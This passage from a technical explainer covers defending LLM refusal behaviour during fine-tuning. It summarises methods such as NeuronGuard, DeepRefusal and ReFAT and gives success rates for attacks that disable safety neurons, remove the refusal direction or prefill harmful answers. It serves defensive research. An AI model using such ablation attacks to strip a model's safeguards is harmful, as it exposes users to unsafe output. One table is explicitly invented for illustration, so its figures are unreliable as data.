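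NeuronGuard then deliberately makes this list go out of date. For harmful prompts, it adds three terms to the training loss:

refusal loss + refusal loss with the listed neurons set to zero + KL divergence between the two outputs

The second term rewards the model for refusing while its current safety neurons are switched off, so only the rest of the network can learn from that term. As other neurons start to distinguish harmful prompts, the next refresh adds them to the list and training switches them off too. This is meant to spread the safety signal across so many neurons that an attacker can't remove it by disabling a few. The third term keeps the model's output similar with and without the listed neurons. When the gradients for safety and for the new task conflict, the method corrects one of them, chosen at random, much as PCGrad does.

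The test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The main attack, NeuroStrike, disables safety neurons in the finished model. It succeeded 89% of the time with no defence, 29% with a list made once, and 4% with the refreshed list. The one-off list came from another method, SafeNeuron, which selects neurons by a different rule, so part of the difference between 29% and 4% could come from the choice of neurons rather than from refreshing the list.

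Changing only the refresh interval gives a cleaner comparison. The table's jailbreak column shows the result for the most successful of five prompt-only attacks.

| Steps between refreshes | NeuroStrike succeeds | Best jailbreak succeeds | Accuracy on reviews | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 1% | 88% | 2,628 s |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 90% | 1,427 s |
| 200 | 4% | 1% | 93% | 829 s |
| 400 | 10% | 5% | 93% | 673 s |
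| 800 | 26% | 17% | 93% | 619 s |

Less frequent refreshes made the model easier to attack, as expected if old lists miss the neurons that now matter. But frequent refreshes also switch off more distinct neurons over the run, which could make the model more robust even if the lists were inaccurate. Switching off a new random set every 200 steps would help separate these explanations.

Switching neurons off during training isn't enough on its own either. Without the KL term, NeuroStrike succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 71% after ordinary refusal training. With all three terms, an attacker who searched for safety neurons and removed them five times in a row succeeded only 9% of the time, compared with 83% on the undefended model.

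*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to refusal mechanisms. It trains the model to refuse while all the mechanisms found so far are disabled, so the model can't return to an earlier one. The paper warns that repeatedly disabling mechanisms can harm answers to benign prompts or teach the model to refuse everything.

### When a recomputed direction is worse than an old one

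Measurements repeated during fine-tuning can be less reliable than one made beforehand. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which trains a model to refuse while randomly removing the refusal direction from its activations at different layers and tokens. The researchers tried recomputing the direction during training but found the result "very unstable". The recomputed directions rarely passed both of the tests used by Arditi and colleagues, which require a direction to cause refusals when added and prevent them when removed. The researchers therefore kept a single direction computed before training.

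The options were compared on Llama-3-8B under two attacks. One removes the refusal direction from the finished model, and the other starts the model's answer with harmful text.

| Direction removed during training | Attack removes the direction | Attack starts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, computed beforehand | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| A separate direction for each layer | 77.4% | 0.4% |
| Directions recomputed during training | 75.8% | 76.2% |

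The results are weaker evidence against re-measurement than they appear, because the recomputed version also used a separate direction for each layer, following an earlier method. Separate directions did just as badly against the first attack without any recomputing, so they may have caused that failure. But they can't explain the failure against the second attack.

That earlier method, ReFAT, worked well in its developers' own tests. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, recomputed the directions every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. Attacks that removed the refusal direction then succeeded 10.4% of the time on Llama-3-8B, compared with 50.8% after ordinary refusal training. The corresponding rates were 21.1% and 70.0% on Mistral-7B, and 18.8% and 44.2% on Gemma-7B. The extra measurements added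 only about half a forward pass per training step. These results show that recomputing the directions can work, but Yu and colleagues didn't compare it with using a fixed direction.

So few prompts could make a direction unstable even in an unchanged model. With 4,096 dimensions and the same separation between harmful and harmless prompts as in the earlier noise-floor example, two estimates from 32 prompts of each kind would have an expected cosine of

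256 / (256 + 256) = 0.5

or an apparent rotation of 60 degrees. This noise may do little harm in ReFAT, since removing a slightly different direction each time could even teach the model not to depend on any one of them. It would be a much bigger problem for a method that anchors activations to the direction, because the anchor would keep moving at random. A developer who recomputes a direction for that purpose needs many more prompts, and should repeat the two tests that Xie and colleagues used before replacing the old direction.

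### A procedure for checking an old list

Suppose a developer plans to freeze 5% of a chat model's neurons to protect refusals during 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. The following procedure would test whether the original list still identifies neurons that matter:

1. Before training, make the list twice with two different sets of prompts of the same kind. The overlap gives the noise floor.
2. Take 400 other harmful prompts. Replace the listed neurons' activations with their averages and count how many refusals disappear. Do the same for 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.
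3. At steps 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, make two new lists and repeat the removal tests with the initial set, one of the current sets and the 20 random sets.
4. Stop using the initial set when its effect falls within the range of the random sets.

The checks are closer together at the start because roles often change most early in training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, the circuit had moved most of its final distance from its original form after one epoch, and ProCon applies its penalty early because the refusal direction changes on a similar schedule. The checks also have to use the actual run with the frozen neurons, because the copying circuit moved further when the researchers trained only selected matrices (a final distance of 1.72) than when they trained everything (1.35).

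The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the procedure. The last three columns show how many percentage points the refusal rate falls when the developer removes each set.

| Step | Overlap of two current lists | Overlap with initial list | Initial set | Current set | 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | – | 40 | 40 | 0 to 6 |
| 10 | 85% | 84% | 40 | 40 | 0 to 6 |
| 30 | 83% | 78% | 37 | 39 | 0 to 6 |
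| 100 | 74% | 60% | 26 | 37 | 0 to 7 |
| 300 | 78% | 41% | 12 | 38 | 1 to 7 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 33% | 5 | 39 | 0 to 7 |

At step 10, the new list of neurons differs from the initial one by no more than the noise. At step 100, the new list shares only 60% of its neurons with the initial one, but two lists made at that step share only 74%, so part of the mismatch is noise. The developer therefore has to measure the noise floor again at every check. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, the correlation between two measurements of the copying circuit fell from 0.63 before training to 0.16 after two epochs, then rose to 0.89 by the end.

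The developer should use the removal tests to decide whether to keep the list. At step 300, the initial set still has a larger effect than any of the 20 random sets, although the current set's effect is three times the initial set's. If the initial set were no better than a random one, it would have only a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of beating all 20. At step 1,000, the initial set's effect of 5 points is within the random range, so the developer should stop using the list.

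This rule gives the latest point at which to stop using the old list, and a careful developer would switch earlier. In the example, the old list fails somewhere between steps 300 and 1,000, so training could have protected the wrong neurons for up to 700 steps. The developer could go back to the checkpoint at step 300 and continue with the current list.

If removing the current set also has little effect, the role may have spread across many neurons, which NeuronGuard is designed to produce, or other neurons may be compensating for the missing ones. In both cases, a longer list made by the same method might not help. If removing the initial set makes the model refuse more often, those neurons now suppress refusals on balance, and the developer should stop protecting them immediately.

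The procedure requires about 55,000 answers, most of them for the random sets. Each answer needs only enough tokens to show whether the model refuses. A developer with less compute could save 24,000 answers by testing the random sets only at steps 0, 100 and 1,000, but should still compare the initial and current sets every time.
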